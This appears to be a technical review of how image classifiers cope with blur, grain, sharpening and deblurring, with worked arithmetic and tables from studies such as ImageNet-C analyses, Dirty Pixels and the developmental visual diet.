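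Some networks rely on coarse clues even for classes that differ mainly in fine texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50s on images such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. They then removed one frequency band at a time from the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. Most of the accuracy came from a few of the lowest frequencies, which they attribute to background effects such as shading. When they removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%, so the networks had been underusing finer detail that was more useful.

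Networks trained on the complete images lost little accuracy under mild Gaussian blur. Fog, which mainly changes broad patterns, cut accuracy by as much as 70%. So a network can tolerate blur because it never learned to use the right detail, in which case high accuracy under blur would be a bad sign. The blur result is only weak support for this, because ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian blur leaves most of the contrast in stripes 8 pixels apart. Even a network that relied on fairly fine texture might have stayed accurate. For the networks trained without the lowest frequencies, accuracy under blur sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Şirin and colleagues explain this as a balance between learning better clues and depending on clues that blur destroys.

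### Where the errors go

If a network defaults to a few classes when detail is missing, its wrong guesses should be concentrated in those classes. Caglar and colleagues looked for this pattern in a task with 16 broad categories and twelve kinds of distortion. They counted errors and also measured how much more often a network mistook A for B than B for A. On average, three of the 16 categories received 63% of a network's wrong guesses. Which categories these were depended on the distortion. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, tended to guess bottle, chair and clock when only fine detail remained, and dog and keyboard under noise.

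With 1,000 classes, there were too few errors per pair of classes to measure the direction of errors, so the study measured how widely each class's errors scattered. The table compares defocus with reduced contrast. ConvNeXt-V2 has no contrast row because it made fewer than 20 errors per class with reduced contrast, too few for the analysis.

| Network and test | Errors per class, out of 50 | Share in the most common wrong class | Effective number of wrong classes |
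|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, defocus, severity 5 | 43.8 | 15% | 24.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2, defocus, severity 5 | 36.1 | 18% | 18.9 |
| ResNet-50, defocus, severity 3 | 33.2 | 17% | 19.6 |
| ViT-B/16, defocus, severity 5 | 30.4 | 18% | 17.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2, defocus, severity 3 | 23.3 | 24% | 12.7 |
| ViT-B/16, contrast, severity 5 | 24.1 | 58% | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50, contrast, severity 5 | 21.2 | 22% | 12.7 |

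Under defocus, ConvNeXt-V2 spreads its errors about as widely as the other two networks. Reduced contrast instead concentrates ViT-B/16's errors, and more than half of a typical class's errors go to a single wrong class. Under strong noise, the same network also made 24.1 errors per class but spread them over an effective 15.7 classes, so the concentration isn't a side effect of making fewer errors.

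For ResNet-50, the difference between defocus and contrast is less clear. Its errors cover about half as many classes under reduced contrast, but it also makes about half as many errors. The small number of errors also distorts the comparison with simulated errors, which had an effective number of about 46. A class with 24 errors can't spread them over more than 24 wrong classes, so the real errors couldn't reach 46 in any row of the table. The real errors do favour particular classes, but the comparison exaggerates how strongly.

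It remains an open question whether a small group of classes attracts errors from all the others. Caglar and colleagues also conclude that no such group exists, because a 50 × 50 block of the error table held only about 3.5% of all errors. They built the block from the classes that attract the most wrong guesses and the classes mistaken for them. But 50 classes out of 1,000 produce only around 5% of all errors, so the block could hold no more than about that share even if every wrong guess in the test named the same class.

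### Losses class by class

We found no published table of per-class accuracy under ImageNet-C's blurs, so we cannot reliably say which classes lose the most and least accuracy. Anyone could calculate the figures for defocus from the full error tables that Caglar and colleagues have released.

The closest published results are for small images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports a ResNet-56's accuracy on each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10-C, including under defocus. Class number 6, which is "dog" if the usual order applies, was the most vulnerable under most of the corruptions, and the gap was especially large for frost and pixelation. This may be because a small, damaged picture of a dog is easy to mistake for one of a cat.

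A class-by-class table for ImageNet would need careful reading, because accuracy can shift between classes that look alike. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), blurring only people's faces greatly lowered accuracy for masks and harmonicas, as expected for objects that overlap with faces. But accuracy also dropped sharply for Eskimo dogs and rose sharply for Siberian huskies, although most pictures of these dogs contain no human face. The two breeds look alike, and predictions had shifted from Eskimo dog towards husky. The changes were much smaller in top-5 accuracy.

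## Sharpened and deblurred images

Sharpening a photograph might make it easier to classify when detail is missing, because sharpening and deblurring strengthen fine stripe patterns. They also strengthen grain and can add bands and ripples that were never in the scene. The arithmetic of sharpening is much better established than its effect on classifiers. ImageNet-C has no sharpening test, and most of the available measurements come from research on other questions.

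### Grain

Grain varies randomly from pixel to pixel, so blurring an image averages most of it out. Unsharp masking adds the difference between the image and its blurred copy back to the image, which amplifies the grain along with the detail.

The amount depends on the blur kernel. A common small one is the 3 × 3 binomial kernel, which gives the central pixel a weight of 4/16, each of the four pixels beside it 2/16, and each corner 1/16. With an amount of 1, a sharpened pixel is twice the original minus the blurred value. The centre then has a weight of 2 − 4/16 = 1.75, the four sides −0.125 and the corners −0.0625. If the grain in each pixel is independent, its standard deviation grows by the square root of the summed squares:

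noise gain = √(1.75² + 4 × 0.125² + 4 × 0.0625²) = 1.77

With an amount of 2, the same calculation gives 2.56. If the grain has a standard deviation of 10 brightness steps (out of 256), the first setting raises it to nearly 18 and the second to nearly 26. A wider blur leaves almost no grain in the blurred copy, so the gain approaches 1 + amount. One example in scikit-image's manual uses a radius of 5 and an amount of 2, which multiplies independent grain by 2.99.

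Sharpening multiplies the contrast of the subject and the grain by the same factor at any one stripe spacing, so the grain hides no more of the subject at that spacing than before. But the factor is larger for fine patterns than for coarse ones. A sharpening amount of 1 doubles the contrast of stripes 2 pixels apart and leaves the broadest stripes unchanged. Because grain is strongest relative to the subject in fine patterns, it makes up a larger share of the sharpened picture than of the original. A network that responds strongly to fine patterns may well do worse on the sharpened picture.

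### Bands beside an edge

Suppose a dark area with a brightness of 50 meets a bright area of 200 along a vertical edge. The table shows six neighbouring pixels across the edge, three on each side, with the binomial kernel.

| Pixel | Dark 3 | Dark 2 | Dark 1 | Bright 1 | Bright 2 | Bright 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Blurred copy | 50 | 50 | 87.5 | 162.5 | 200 | 200 |
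| Sharpened, amount 1 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 237.5 | 200 | 200 |
| Sharpened, amount 2 | 50 | 50 | −25 | 275 | 200 | 200 |
| Amount 1, applied twice | 50 | 59.4 | −53.1 | 303.1 | 190.6 | 200 |

With an amount of 1, the last dark pixel drops to 12.5 and the first bright one rises to 237.5. This change, called overshoot, makes the edge look crisper at normal viewing size. With an amount of 2, the values would be −25 and 275, but an ordinary image file can only store 0 to 255, so the software stores 0 and 255 instead, which is called clipping.

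Without clipping, sharpening can be reversed, apart from small rounding errors. The formula multiplies every stripe pattern by a factor between 1 and 1 + amount, so a program that knows the settings can recover the original by dividing by the same factors.

Clipping removes that possibility, because different originals can end up identical. Take a dark line one pixel wide on a background of 200. If the line's brightness is 20, sharpening with an amount of 2 gives −160 on the line and 290 on either side. If its brightness is 90, the results are −20 and 255. After clipping, both lines are 0 with 255 on either side. Every line brightness from 0 to 90 gives this same result, so no program can tell which one the original had. The loss may not matter much to a classifier, since the line is still there, but any shading within fine markings can vanish.

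### Ringing

Deblurring tries to undo a known or estimated blur by dividing the contrast of each stripe pattern in the image by the fraction that survived. After a Gaussian blur with σ = 2, stripes 4 pixels apart keep 0.7% of their contrast, so restoring them means multiplying by 139, which also amplifies the grain at that spacing 139 times. For stripes 2 pixels apart, the factor is about 370 million, large enough that even the rounding errors in an otherwise perfect image file would hide the picture.

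Practical methods therefore limit the gain. A standard choice is the Wiener filter, which in its simplest form is:

gain = R ÷ (R² + k)

Here R is the share of contrast that survived the blur, and k is larger for noisier pictures. With k = 0.01, the gain never exceeds 5.

| Stripe spacing | Contrast after blur, σ = 2 | Gain for full recovery | Gain with k = 0.01 | Contrast after deblurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
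| 16 pixels | 73% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 98% |
| 8 pixels | 29% | 3.4 | 3.1 | 89% |
| 6 pixels | 11% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 55% |
| 5 pixels | 4% | 24 | 3.6 | 15% |
| 4 pixels | 0.7% | 139 | 0.7 | 0.5% |

Deblurring restores stripes 8 pixels apart almost completely but cannot recover those 4 pixels apart. This rapid drop in recovery causes ringing. A sharp edge is a sum of stripes of every spacing, whose peaks and troughs cancel everywhere except at the edge. Without the finest stripes, the rest no longer cancel completely and leave ripples that fade with distance from the edge.

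If a filter keeps every pattern coarser than some limit and removes all the finer ones, the first ripple overshoots by about 9% of the edge's height. For the edge from 50 to 200, this gives about 37 on the dark side and 213 on the bright side. Further ripples follow, as far apart as the finest stripes the filter keeps. A more gradual cutoff gives weaker ripples. Defocus can also lead to ripples, because the disk kernel completely removes stripes at some spacings. With a radius of 8 pixels, it removes stripes about 13 pixels apart, which can leave ripples at about that spacing.

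Resizing can cause ripples even in photographs that nobody has deblurred, because many resizing filters give some pixels negative weights to keep edges crisp. When a common version of bicubic interpolation doubles the width of a picture, a new pixel halfway between two old ones gets weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 from the nearest four. Just outside the edge in the example, this produces 40.6 on the dark side and 209.4 on the bright side. The Lanczos filter, which uses six pixels, gives about 33 on the dark side and then 54 a pixel further out, so a faint light ripple follows the dark one. The small test pictures in *LR0.FM* were enlarged with bicubic interpolation, so they probably had similar faint bands.

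Cameras usually sharpen pictures before saving them, and a second round of sharpening exaggerates the bands left by the first as if they were detail. In the last row of the edge table, the dark band falls far below zero, and beyond it is a lighter band (59.4) that was in neither the scene nor the once-sharpened picture. Independent grain grows by a factor of 3.27 over the two rounds. A person who means to sharpen a phone picture only a little may therefore add ripples without knowing it.

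### Deblurring before classification

Vasiljevic and colleagues tested whether deblurring could replace training on blurred photographs. They blurred ten ImageNet photographs per class with a disk of radius 8, then deblurred them with Zoran and Weiss's 2011 method, which uses the typical patterns in small patches of natural photographs. VGG-16 then classified the results at 256 pixels.

| Network and pictures | Top-5 accuracy |
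|---|---|
| Original VGG-16, sharp | 90.60% |
| Original VGG-16, blurred | 61.57% |
| Original VGG-16, deblurred | 87.00% |
| Fine-tuned on sharp and four defocus blurs, blurred | 87.15% |
| Fine-tuned on this blur only, blurred | 88.3% |

Deblurring recovered 88% of the loss without any change to the network. With 10,000 pictures, the gap of 0.15 points between deblurring and the mixed fine-tuning is well within chance, so the two did equally well. Ringing and other flaws left by the deblurring can't have lowered the network's accuracy by more than about 3.6 points, even though the network had been trained only on ordinary photographs.

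But the test conditions were close to ideal for deblurring. The program was given the exact kernel, which a real system would have to estimate. Vasiljevic and colleagues also added no sensor noise. In a camera, the sensor adds noise after the lens has blurred the light. In the experiment, the blur also smoothed any noise already in the photograph. A disk of radius 8 covers about 200 pixels, so it would have reduced independent noise to about a fourteenth of its original level. Deblurring therefore had mainly rounding errors to amplify.

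Deblurring was also slow, at about four minutes per picture on a graphics processor, so the 10,000 test pictures would take one processor four weeks. Faster methods exist now, but they still need a good match to the real blur, as Lee and colleagues' tests with SAM 2 showed.

### When the photograph is grainy

To find out what real lenses and sensors do together, Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2017), in *Dirty Pixels*, measured the blur and grain of a Nexus 5 phone's rear camera. They photographed test charts to get a separate blur kernel for each part of the frame, and grey patches to measure the grain. Their simulation blurs the scene first:

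recorded brightness = α × Poisson(blurred scene ÷ α) + Gaussian noise

The Poisson part represents the random arrival of light, and α sets its strength. The Gaussian part represents noise that doesn't depend on brightness. The simulation then clips the result to the range the file can hold. Diamond and colleagues ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through it at several light levels and classified them with Inception-v4, a leading CNN at the time. The figures are top-1 accuracies.

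| Light level | No blur | Centre of the lens | Off centre | Edge of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 80.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% | 67.6% |
| 24 lux | 75.0% | 74.9% | 73.1% | 61.6% |
| 6 lux | 63.6% | 64.0% | 61.1% | 37.7% |
| 3 lux | 45.5% | 47.4% | 43.7% | 19.7% |

Without noise, the blur at the edge of the frame costs 13 points. At 3 lux, it costs 26, even though there is less accuracy left to lose. These dim, blurred pictures are the ones that most need deblurring, and also the ones in which deblurring would amplify the most grain. (Oddly, the slight blur at the centre of the lens raised accuracy a little in the dimmest light. It can't have smoothed the grain, because the grain came afterwards, and the reason isn't obvious.)

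Diamond and colleagues warn that conventional clean-up doesn't necessarily help. Inception-v4 labelled a grainy picture of jelly beans as a library. After BM3D, a standard denoising program, was applied, it labelled the picture as a vending machine. Diamond and colleagues then added a denoising and deblurring stage to the classifier and trained the two together to improve classification rather than to produce a pleasing picture. This did better than either conventional clean-up or retraining the classifier alone.

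The combined system's images had lower PSNR, the usual measure of fidelity to the originals, but kept more fine detail, along with more grain and artefacts. This suggests that grain and artefacts aren't harmful in themselves if the classifier has learned to work with them, and that a denoiser that removes them along with useful texture can do more harm than good.

Light blurring is a simpler remedy for grain. In *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain*, Heravi, Aghdam and Puig (2015) took test images that each network had classified correctly and made 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level. They then classified the copies with and without light smoothing by a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter (σ = 0.5). The table compares AlexNet on the everyday objects of Caltech101 with a small CNN on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. Noise is measured in brightness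 steps.

| Standard deviation of noise | AlexNet, not smoothed | AlexNet, smoothed | CIFAR-10 network, not smoothed | CIFAR-10 network, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 93.6% | 90.3% |
| 15 | 95.7% | 96.5% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 93.7% | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| 40 | 65.2% | 73.8% | 42.4% | 65.3% |

Smoothing generally lowers accuracy at noise levels up to 10 and raises it at levels of 15 and above. On nearly clean CIFAR-10 images, it lowers accuracy by 9 points, which Heravi and colleagues attribute to the loss of important detail in such small pictures. At a noise level of 40, it raises accuracy by 23 points. Smoothing made little difference for a network that recognizes traffic signs, presumably because the signs have bold, simple shapes.

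The smoothing filter reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to 64% of its original value, so noise of 40 falls to about 26. Smoothing recovers much less accuracy than this reduction would suggest. AlexNet scored 73.8% on the smoothed pictures, compared with 86.7% on unsmoothed ones with noise of 25. Smoothing had also weakened the subject's detail, and the remaining noise was coarser.

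The same results give a rough idea of what sharpening might do to a grainy photograph. Sharpening with the binomial kernel and an amount of 1 raises noise from 20 to about 35, and AlexNet's accuracy without smoothing falls from 91.4% at 20 to 73.0% at 35. The real loss might be smaller, because sharpening also strengthens the subject's detail. This is a guess from someone else's table and would need to be tested on sharpened, grainy pictures.

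### Sharpening clean photographs

The most direct test of sharpening comes from research on adversarial attacks, or tiny changes computed to fool a network. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, sharpened photographs as a protection against later attacks, and they also checked what the sharpening did on its own. Their networks included old and new CNNs as well as transformers. The photographs came from a 2017 contest on adversarial attacks. The filter was:

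sharpened = original + α × Laplacian(original)

The Laplacian here compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. With the usual weights, 8 for the pixel and −1 for each neighbour, the settings translate into the terms used above.

| Setting | Noise gain | Edge from 50 to 200 becomes | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.10 | 1.82 | 5 and 245 | 0.2% |
| α = 0.25 | 3.08 | −62.5 and 312.5, clipped to 0 and 255 | 1.5% |

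The milder setting is about as strong as unsharp masking with an amount of 1, and it barely changed accuracy. The stronger one goes well beyond an amount of 2 and must clip the pixels beside many strong edges, but it changed accuracy by only 1.5%. Liang and Pun call these changes "fluctuation", which doesn't specify whether accuracy rose or fell, but they present them as a drawback. On clean photographs, these classifiers tolerate overshoot and clipping far better than serious blur. However, an average over many networks could hide one that did badly, and the test didn't cover grainy photographs, where the arithmetic gives the most reason to expect problems.

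The sharpening lowered the average success rate of untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, by 12.7%. For attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer, the rate fell from 10.7% to 4.1%.

Liang and Pun computed attacks against ten networks, averaged them for each photograph, and compared the average with the photograph's Laplacian, which sharpens a picture when added to it and blurs it slightly when subtracted. The cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 1 means identical patterns, 0 unrelated ones and −1 opposites. The changes that fool many networks at once therefore include a faint blur. This fits the idea that networks rely on fine detail, which may help explain why they fail on blurred images.

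However, the blur is only a small part of the attack. A cosine of −0.2 means that it accounts for 0.2², or 4%, of the attack's energy. This is hard to reconcile with Liang and Pun's description of it as a "critical component". In the fifth of the picture with the strongest detail, the share is nearly 9%. For attacks on a single network, the cosine was close to zero.

Sharpening did slightly more harm than blur in a test of a system that diagnoses eye diseases from colour photographs of the retina. In *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked their system's stability by blurring the photographs with a Gaussian of σ = 1 or sharpening them with a 3 × 3 kernel.

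| Test | Unchanged | Blurred | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 disease labels, precision | 0.837 | 0.811 | 0.816 |
| 20 disease labels, F1 | 0.683 | 0.652 | 0.648 |
| Severity of diabetic damage, accuracy | 84.2% | 83.1% | 82.5% |
| Severity of diabetic damage, kappa | 0.861 | 0.842 | 0.833 |

Precision is the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. F1 also takes missed cases into account, and kappa measures agreement with the true grades after allowing for chance. Averaged over all the scores that Zhang and colleagues report, blur lowered performance on the disease labels by 2.25% and sharpening lowered it by 2.48%. For severity, blur lowered performance by 1.45% and sharpening by 2.31%.

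These differences are too small to show that sharpening is worse than blur. The severity test has 3,759 photographs, so the 0.6-point gap in accuracy is about 23 photographs. The strengths weren't matched either, since a blur of σ = 1 is mild. The paper calls its sharpening kernel "standard" without giving the values. If it was the common one with 5 in the middle and −1 on four sides, it multiplies independent grain by 5.4 and changes the values on either side of the edge from 50 and 200 to −100 and 350. In that case the test compared a light blur with very heavy sharpening, and it's perhaps surprising that the system lost so little accuracy.

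### Camera settings

Sharpening is only one of the steps a camera's processor applies to a picture, and the network receives the combined result. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (Oala, Aversa and colleagues, 2022) presents a software version of this processing. It subtracts the sensor's dark level, fills in the missing colours at each pixel, corrects the colours, sharpens, removes noise, and then adjusts the brightness curve. Because sharpening comes before denoising, it amplifies the noise that the denoiser then has to handle.

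One dataset contains 17,856 pictures, made by running 1,488 unprocessed microscope and drone images through twelve versions of the processing. All twelve pictures made from an image show the same scene through the same lens, so any difference in a network's answers must come from the processing. Every processing step is also differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in any setting would change the network's error. An engineer could use this to find settings to avoid without taking new pictures.

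Oala and colleagues also argue that adding noise to a finished picture, as many robustness tests do, can produce images that no camera would. For example, sharpening turns independent noise into noise in which a pixel that is too bright tends to have neighbours that are too dark, so noise added afterwards has a different texture from noise that went through the camera's processing.

*ISP4ML* (2019) measured how much individual processing steps affect accuracy when a network's training and test images are processed the same way. Conventional denoising raised average accuracy by 0.27% on raw sensor images and 0.09% on ordinary colour images, both within the normal variation between training runs. The largest gain, 5.8%, came from tone mapping, which adjusts the brightness curve so that dark areas take up more of the available range. How a camera distributes brightness may therefore affect accuracy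 more than how well it removes grain. A network might react quite differently if the camera settings change after training.

### Sharpening as part of training

The best argument for sharpening is that it might help a network learn. In *Unsharp Masking Layer*, Carranza-Rojas, Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues (2019) made unsharp masking the first layer of a CNN, with settings learned during training. They report gains of 9.49% on PlantCLEF, a plant identification contest, and 2.42% on CIFAR-100. Sharpening could plausibly help with plants, since leaf veins and edges can distinguish similar species.

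Unsharp masking with a fixed kernel is a convolution, and so is a CNN's own first layer, so in principle a CNN with slightly larger first-layer filters could compute the same result without the sharpening layer. If the benefit is real, it probably comes from giving training a better starting point. Carranza-Rojas and colleagues similarly describe the layer as a way of injecting prior knowledge, and they claim the benefit for simple CNNs in particular.

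Bu, Lazarou and Stathaki (2024), in *Image edge enhancement for effective image classification*, ran an edge detector on each colour channel of the training pictures and added the resulting lines to the pictures. They trained on the originals and the enhanced copies together, then tested on unenhanced pictures.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | With edge-enhanced copies |
|---|---|---|
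| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 49.26% | 54.96% |
| Nine-layer CNN, CIFAR-10 | 72.61% | 76.64% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech101 | 72.83% | 74.39% |

The two gains on CIFAR-10 are too large to attribute to the choice of test pictures. The third gain, on Caltech101, could be chance, because there were only 2,893 test pictures. When both sides of the comparison also used random flips and crops, the gains were between 3.16 and 3.97 points for LeNet-5 and between 0.96 and 1.97 for ResNet-18, so the edges seem to add something that ordinary augmentation doesn't.

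But the baseline networks were weak. LeNet-5 dates from 1998, and a score of 77% on CIFAR-10 is far below the 96% of a Wide ResNet. The enhanced copies also doubled the number of pictures in each pass through the data. Bu and colleagues say their method trains more efficiently because ResNet-18 reached its best score after 56 passes instead of 86. Those 56 passes included as many pictures as 112 ordinary ones, so the method needed more computation, and some of the accuracy gain may come from the extra training.

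The edge detector first blurs the picture with σ = 3, a heavy blur for an image 32 pixels wide, and then draws thin lines where it finds strong edges. The enhanced copies therefore emphasize outlines but leave fine texture unchanged, so the method is not quite sharpening. If the copies help, it may be because they lead the network to rely more on coarse shape, which is closer to the effect of blurred training pictures than to that of a sharpening filter.

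## Training from blurred to sharp images, and the comparison with people

If people can name the object in a blurred photograph but a network can't, missing detail isn't the reason the network fails. Dodge and Karam (2017) made this comparison in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, using photographs of ten dog breeds because related classes are hard to tell apart.

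Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person looked through 25 sharp photographs of every breed, classified 50 more as a check, and then took a test on 200 new ones, half of them blurred and half noisy. The blur had a σ of 2 to 10 pixels, in five levels, and the noise had a standard deviation of 40 to 200 brightness steps. People saw the worst version of each photograph first. A correct answer also counted as correct for the milder versions. After a wrong answer, the person saw a milder version later in the test.

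Dodge and Karam put VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3 through the same procedure after training a new last layer for each network on the 250 sharp example photographs. They also fine-tuned copies of the networks on blur or noise, distorting half of the photographs in each batch.

Dodge and Karam dropped the data of one participant who scored 8% on the check. The others averaged 92.9% on sharp photographs, about the same as the networks. On blurred and noisy photographs, people did much better than all three networks, even the fine-tuned ones. At high distortion, the original networks classified most of the dogs as one or two breeds. There was also little correlation between people's errors and the networks' errors.

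The blurred photographs therefore contained detail that the networks weren't using. The result for the fine-tuned networks is less convincing, because they presumably had only the same 250 photographs to learn from. VGG-16 had recovered most of the accuracy it had lost when it was fine-tuned on the whole ImageNet training set.

The scoring also favours anyone whose guesses vary. By the mildest blur, a person guessing at random has had five tries at each picture, each with a one-in-ten chance of being right, which gives a score of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A network that calls every blurred dog a basenji scores 10%. A person who recognises a repeated picture can also rule out their earlier answers. Only the scores at the strongest blur avoid this problem, because everyone has had just one try.

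A network with more training photographs came much closer to people. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, collected 6,817 answers from 170 people on sharp, blurred and otherwise filtered photographs. They trained an AlexNet from scratch on 40,517 photographs, blurring half of each batch at σ = 4. Its accuracy fell with increasing blur much as people's did, up to σ = 16. The task was easier, though, because it used 16 broad classes, such as bear, clock and knife.

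### A poor start as an advantage

Babies are born with blurry vision. A newborn's acuity is around 20/600 or worse, so a baby has to be within 20 feet of something to make out what an adult with normal sight can make out at 600. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) proposed that this poor early acuity is useful. A baby who can't see fine detail has to rely on coarse structure spread over a wide area, and may continue to do so once its sight improves.

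The hypothesis may explain why children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognizing faces even after surgeons remove the cataracts. Vogelsang and colleagues suggested that these children's first clear view of the world is too sharp, whereas the standard explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning faces. The US National Eye Institute, which funded the work, concluded that such children may benefit if their sight improves more gradually after surgery.

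Vogelsang and colleagues tested the idea on a version of AlexNet that learned to recognize faces. They compared four training schedules: sharp throughout, blurred throughout at σ = 4, sharp then blurred, and blurred then sharp. Averaged over test images with blur from σ = 0 to 4, the blurred-then-sharp schedule did best. It also produced first-layer filters that responded to broader patterns. On sharp faces alone, however, it did worse than training on sharp faces throughout, as Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) point out in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*.

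### The developmental visual diet

Babies also see little contrast and little colour. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) combines published measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule called the developmental visual diet (DVD). Each pass through the training photographs corresponds to an age, and software alters the photographs to match vision at that age.

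For acuity, it applies a Gaussian blur:

σ = 4 × (20/600) × image width ÷ (100 × acuity)

In a photograph 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 corresponds to a blur of σ = 9, 20/100 to σ = 1.5, and 20/20 to σ = 0.3, which is too little to matter.

For contrast, the software splits the photograph into stripe patterns and deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

threshold = β × power of the strongest pattern × (1 − C) ÷ max(age/λ, 1)

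Here C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1, and age is in months. The settings β and λ control how high the threshold starts and how fast it falls. With β at 0.0001, the value Lu and colleagues used in two of their three main versions, the threshold at birth removes every pattern with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. For colour, the software mixes a grey copy of the photograph with the original, and the share of the original grows with age.

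The three versions differ mainly in how fast the network's simulated age increases: one month per pass through the training data for DVD-S, two for DVD-B and four for DVD-P. Lu and colleagues chose these versions from a search on a small dataset, then used the same settings on larger ones. The table shows ResNet-50s trained on ecoset, a dataset of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The last column gives the share of shape choices on Geirhos and colleagues' images with conflicting shape and texture, on which adults score about 96%.

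| Training | Top-1 accuracy, sharp photographs | Shape choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 34% |
| DVD-P | 65.0% | 70% |
| DVD-B | 58.7% | 83% |
| DVD-S | – | 90% |

On sharp photographs, DVD-P was slightly more accurate than ordinary training, while DVD-B was 4.3 points less accurate. But tolerance of damaged images generally increased from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S.

A high score on the conflicting images doesn't guarantee that a network uses shape in other tasks, so Lu and colleagues also tested models on 6,874 pictures in which the outline of a familiar object, such as a teapot, is hidden in the arrangement of a scene. DVD-S identified the object in 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 14.3% for one trained on repainted photographs, and 15.2% for the multimodal assistant GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4o may be unfair, because Lu and colleagues write that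 they told the assistants to look for the hidden shape, but in the prompt they print, they only ask for one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names.

The comparison between DVD-B and an ordinary ResNet-50 used photographs degraded in 16 ways, four each of noise, blur, weather and image-quality faults, at five severities. At high severities, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ResNet-50 under noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate under image-quality faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. These ratios don't show how usable the network is, because a doubling could mean going from 10% to 20% or from 35% to 70%. In a separate test with Gaussian blur, DVD-B's accuracy roughly followed that of 20 people from an earlier experiment, while the ordinary network's dropped sharply.

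The gain on blur could come from familiarity, because the diet includes many blurred photographs. The ordinary network had also seen some, since both networks used Gaussian blur as a routine augmentation. The gains on noise and snow are harder to explain this way, because the diet contains neither. They are consistent with the idea that the network trained on the diet depends less on fine detail.

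Lu and colleagues also compared DVD-B with networks trained on adversarial images. DVD-B matched or outperformed them on most of the natural degradations, though not on JPEG compression, and took less than a quarter of the time to train.

### Contrast or blur?

Lu and colleagues trained networks on every combination of the three changes to find out which part of the diet matters. The complete diet raised shape choices from 34% to 85% in this comparison. Contrast alone raised them to 73%, blur with colour to 44%, and blur alone to 41%. Contrast alone also helped against most of the degradations, while blur alone or colour alone helped mainly with motion blur, defocus and JPEG compression. Each combination was trained only once, but the gap between contrast and blur is large.

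Lu and colleagues conclude that contrast sensitivity matters more than acuity, contrary to earlier work that focused on blur. But their contrast step also removes fine detail, because the weak patterns below the threshold must be mostly fine ones. The step works rather like a low-pass filter that keeps the strongest edges.

The changes in acuity and contrast sensitivity also last for different lengths of time. Children's acuity approaches adult levels within a few years. If that takes three years, a network that ages two months per pass sees serious blur in only the first 18 of its 300 passes. Contrast sensitivity takes much longer to mature, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this may give it a more lasting influence. Blur might do better if it lasted as long.

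### Mixing blurred and clear photographs

In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) kept blur in the training set throughout training. They trained eight CNN designs from scratch on greyscale ImageNet photographs, using either clear photographs only or one of two mixtures of clear and blurred ones.

| σ in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
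|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak mixture | 69.4% | 21.3% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% | – |
| Strong mixture | 20% | 20% | 20% | – | 20% | – | 20% |

The weak mixture imitates how often things are out of focus in daily life. Jang and Tong estimated this from recordings of people's eye movements during tasks such as making a sandwich. The strong mixture reflects how resolution falls from the centre of the visual field towards the edge.

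Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 corruptions tested, which were ImageNet-C's 15 and four extra ones. The weak mixture helped a little with all of them. The strong mixture helped much more with every type of blur, noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, but it didn't help with fog, frost, snow or low contrast. Networks trained on the strong mixture chose shape over texture more than 60% of the time, compared with the 41% that Lu and colleagues got from blur alone. This supports the suspicion that their blur ended too early to show its full effect, although the networks and training sets also differed.

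The improvement on noise agrees with the result from Müller and colleagues, who also used blur throughout training. Jang and Tong measured which stripe spacings each filter responds to most. Blur training shifted the strongest responses towards broader stripes, so the networks had learned more than a correction for blurred input.

They recommend blur as a standard augmentation, "with minimal downsides in performance". A small share of blurred photographs may be enough. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, blurring between 0% and 100% of the training images, with ten runs at each setting. When every test image had a blur of σ = 2, the network trained only on sharp images scored about 20%. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised accuracy above 80%. Most of the gain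 came with the first 5%, and accuracy levelled off after about 10%.

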